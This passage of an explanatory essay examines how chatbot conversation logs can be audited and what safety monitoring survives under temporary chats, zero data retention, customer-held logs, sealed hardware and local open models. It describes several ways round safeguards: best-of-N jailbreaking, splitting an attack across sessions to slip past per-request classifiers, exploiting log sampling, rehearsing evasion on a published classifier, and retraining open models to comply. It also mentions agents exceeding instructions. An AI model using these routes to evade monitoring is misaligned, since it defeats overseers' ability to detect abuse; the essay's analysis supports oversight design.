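If researchers have to read raw chats, they can do so in a secure room, on a locked-down system that lets them take out only figures that someone has checked. The EU's rules on researcher access allow regulators to require this, and either the company or a third party can run the system. In the self-harm example, the clinicians could read their 2,200 conversations this way. This would protect the users from leaks, but strangers would still read what they wrote.

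Another option is to let an auditor examine the evidence and give the public only the auditor's opinion, as with company accounts. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of the largest services and bars auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR used internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. But the agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

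Readers of that report have to trust METR, but they know what they are taking on trust. An audit of conversation logs could work the same way. Without quoting any conversations, the auditor could report, for instance, that it had read 2,200 of them and found 75% more harmful replies than the company had counted. Accreditation would help readers decide which auditors to trust, especially if a regulator assigned the auditor and the company only paid for the audit.

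### Checking the labels in other ways

A company can test some labels against records that don't depend on a model's judgement. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared the model's description of each session with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. An auditor could easily repeat this check without reading the conversations, but it wouldn't work for a label such as whether a reply encouraged self-harm, because software keeps no automatic record of that.

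Companies can also test their labels on conversations that users choose to share as feedback. Anthropic did this when it estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional, for example because someone wanted advice or companionship. These real conversations resemble ordinary traffic more closely than WildChat does. But few people will press a feedback button after their worst conversations, so the method is weakest for the subjects that matter most here.

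A third method is to plant conversations whose correct labels are already known. Suppose the regulator's clinicians write 100 conversations in which an assistant encourages self-harm, and an auditor mixes them in with the real ones before the company's software labels them. The software catches 43. If clinicians have also read the 200 real conversations that it labelled and confirmed 150, the estimated total is

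150 / 0.43 ≈ 350

This matches the earlier estimate, but the clinicians read only 200 real conversations instead of 2,200. The plausible range is also narrower, from about 280 to 450. But the planted conversations have to be as hard to recognise as real ones. If the clinicians made them too obvious, the software would catch a larger share of them than of real ones, and the estimate would be too low.

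Testers could avoid that problem by chatting with the live product and labelling the replies themselves. But if the chatbot encourages self-harm in 350 of every 100,000 conversations on the subject, they would need almost 29,000 conversations to collect 100 examples. Deliberately provoking the chatbot would be faster, but the results would be less typical of ordinary use.

Live test accounts are better for checking whether the logs are complete. The testers could hold 100 ordinary conversations in March and keep their own copies. In July, they could ask the company to show that all 100 were in the data behind its published rate, which requires access to nobody's chats but their own. If the company had left out 5% of conversations at random, the chance that all 100 would still be there is

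0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

The test would almost certainly expose the omission, but it only works if the company counts all of its traffic. A random sample like those in Anthropic's pilot would miss most of the test conversations even if the company had removed nothing. The test would also fail against a company that removed only its worst conversations, since the testers' chats would all remain in the logs. To catch that, an auditor would need access to the systems that store and delete the logs.

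## What happens to safety monitoring when the developer cannot see or store conversations?

Auditors can examine only the logs a developer has, and a developer has no logs of some conversations. The table lists the main ways to keep conversations from a developer, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Safety work that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Everything, for a limited time | Nearly all of it, until deletion |
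| Zero data retention | Each request, while the model answers it | Checks on single requests, and a record of the results |
| Sealed hardware | Only what the software inside releases | Checks inside the hardware, counts, and reports from users |
| Model on the user's own machine | Nothing | Whatever training built into the model, and reports from users |

### Temporary chats and outside trackers

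A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, and the assistant doesn't use it in later chats. But the developer still receives every message and usually keeps a copy for days or weeks, so classifiers and reviewers can do almost everything they could with an ordinary chat.

Temporary chats do more to keep other companies from seeing conversations. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots. On each, they opened a new account, typed "pregnancy test near me," and recorded what the browser sent until the reply was complete. They searched this traffic for the prompt, the reply, the chat's web address, and the account's name and email, including scrambled versions of each.

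Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from the question and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records visits so site owners can replay them. Fifteen sites shared the chat's address or identifier, mostly through advertising and analytics tags. Claude's site put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, and a customer-support widget collected the title along with the user's name and email.

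Seven of the chatbots have a private mode. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in that mode, no outside company received any content or identifying details. They also report that connections to outside domains fell from 178 to 13, but this exaggerates the drop because the first number covers 20 sites and the second only seven. None of the three sites that leaked readable text has a private mode.

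The result for private chats is encouraging, but it is based on only one short chat per site. Recording began when the private chat opened, so the test would have missed a site sharing the user's name while the ordinary page loaded. The test also can't detect data that a company passes on from its own servers.

### What zero data retention leaves

Zero data retention is mostly for businesses that connect their own software to a model through an API. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and replies in logs for 30 days to look for abuse, but it leaves out those of customers it has approved for zero data retention. These customers become responsible for making sure their users follow the rules. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

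Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic keeps their results even under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic can therefore count how often a customer triggers a classifier. But it can't read the flagged text to see whether the classifier was right, or search old conversations when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

Checking requests one at a time also misses attacks that are spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who gave the example of a person who asks in one chat about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either chat on its own could come from someone who protects the company's network.

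Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a banned request. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Stored classifier results might expose this attack, because the failed attempts could produce many flags. Those results would help much less with the first example, where no single request looks harmful.

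### What the usage studies miss

Clio's published studies and OpenAI's Signals figures mostly leave out business customers, so Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about what people do with chatbots at home, or on personal accounts at work, than about what businesses build with the same models. Even when Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

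A property company with a zero-retention agreement could write software that sends 50,000 tenants' letters to Claude and ranks the tenants by how likely they are to fight an eviction. This could affect more people than all the similar questions landlords type into Claude.ai, but it would never appear as a cluster in the developer's analysis of conversations. Over-refusal is also hidden. If a model kept refusing to answer a hospital's questions about drug doses, the developer might find out only if the hospital complained.

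### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company needs to analyse requests together to detect attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking and state-sponsored espionage. Anthropic now keeps prompts and replies for 30 days, or longer if its software flags them or the law requires it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, typically after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Personal plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those chats.

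Many businesses were angry. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that companies had an "almost allergic reaction." Some feared that AI companies would learn their trade secrets, although OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business data without permission. Others had legal problems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that if a firm lets another company store its data, it may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Regulated industries also have strict rules about who may read legal documents or drug-safety reports.

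Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't adopt it, and they didn't. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention.

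The rule still applies by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. It limits the temporary exemption to Fable models and to customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

OpenAI's API terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and have staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity." Anthropic, by contrast, has narrowed zero retention for a whole class of models rather than customer by customer.

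### Logs in the customer's own cloud

OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, started reaching API customers on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, and OpenAI's announcement describe how it works:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. Software encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where they have to stay for 30 days.
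3. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
5. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

Sampling could be a weakness because an attacker can split a job into several harmless-looking requests. If the system records a random 10% of unflagged traffic, it has about an 8% chance of recording at least two of five such requests. OpenAI may sample suspicious customers more heavily, which would raise this chance.

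Anthropic's system instead analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for stolen passwords, AI agents that exceed their instructions, and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. The system's alerts contain no prompts or replies, so the customer's security team has to look those up in its own records.

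Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should hold the evidence. But he was comparing OpenAI's system with Anthropic's original rule, and Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

Giving the evidence to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen its password or one of its agents has broken into a database, because the customer is then the victim and knows best what normal activity looks like. It makes much less sense if the customer is the offender, because the alert warns them. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the category and severity, and Anthropic's other enforcement systems continue to apply. But neither company's staff could read the conversations to check the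 alert unless the customer agreed to share them.

### How sealed hardware proves what it runs

Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, is meant to stop even the company that operates a server from seeing the data on it. The processor keeps the data in protected memory and proves to the user's device which software is running there. This proof is called remote attestation. Details vary, but it usually works like this:

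1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software would change the hash.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. The user's device sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the software's hash and the public key. The random number shows that the report is new.
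5. The device checks the signature and looks for the hash on a public list of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
6. If both succeed, the device encrypts the conversation so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Stored conversations can have the same protection. A separate service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a server whose report shows that it is running approved software.

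Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's Private Processing is a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it protects privacy. A program that sent every chat to the company's staff would pass all six steps if it were on the approved list, so outsiders have to be able to inspect the approved versions. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody has extracted the secret key.

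A safety classifier can run inside the sealed server and block a reply before the user sees it. The server can also release some information without releasing any conversation text. Apple's design releases only logs and metrics specified in advance, and Google's confidential federated analytics, described earlier, releases only noisy totals. Users can still report a bad reply by sending it to the company themselves.

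However, Apple also routes requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, and uses credentials that don't identify the account. The classifier could refuse a banned request, but it would be very hard to find out that one person had sent 300 versions of it, or to ban that person afterwards.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that technology that hides conversations from the developer can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are awkward because every new classifier changes the software's hash, so the company has to publish the new version before users' devices will accept it. If the published software includes the classifier, attackers can practise evading it on their own copy.

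### Models on the user's own machine

If someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, the developer receives no logs or usage counts and has no account to ban. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but a skilled user can retrain it to comply, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Nearly all of the developer's safety work therefore has to happen before release.

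Forlini reports that more companies are considering open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Running these models requires more technical expertise, and companies may have to accept weaker performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. A small desktop computer can run some open models, but not the most advanced ones.

### Who should get this much secrecy?

People have good reasons to want conversations that nobody else can read. A hospital can use a model on patients' records without exposing them to another company's staff. A dissident is safer if the developer has no log that a government could demand. But the same protection helps a criminal who divides an attack among many sessions. Pogorelec cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. It targeted about 50 organisations, and an AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and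 kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

The dispute is hard to settle because the companies don't say in their announcements how many attacks they caught only by keeping conversations. Anthropic's original rule would look reasonable if there were dozens of serious ones, but if nearly all the attacks they caught also triggered a classifier on a single request, customers would have given up a lot of privacy for little extra safety.

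Developers of the leading commercial models currently give their strongest privacy protection to approved businesses. A bank can hold its own encryption keys, while a dissident with an ordinary ChatGPT account can use temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days. This is unfair to the dissident, but it has a safety reason, because a developer can verify a bank's identity much more easily than that of someone who signed up with an email address.

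Open models weaken the case for mandatory retention of conversations, because abusers can switch to a model that nobody monitors. Mandatory retention is therefore easiest to justify for models much more dangerous than any that people can download, and a developer would need to reconsider it as open models catch up.
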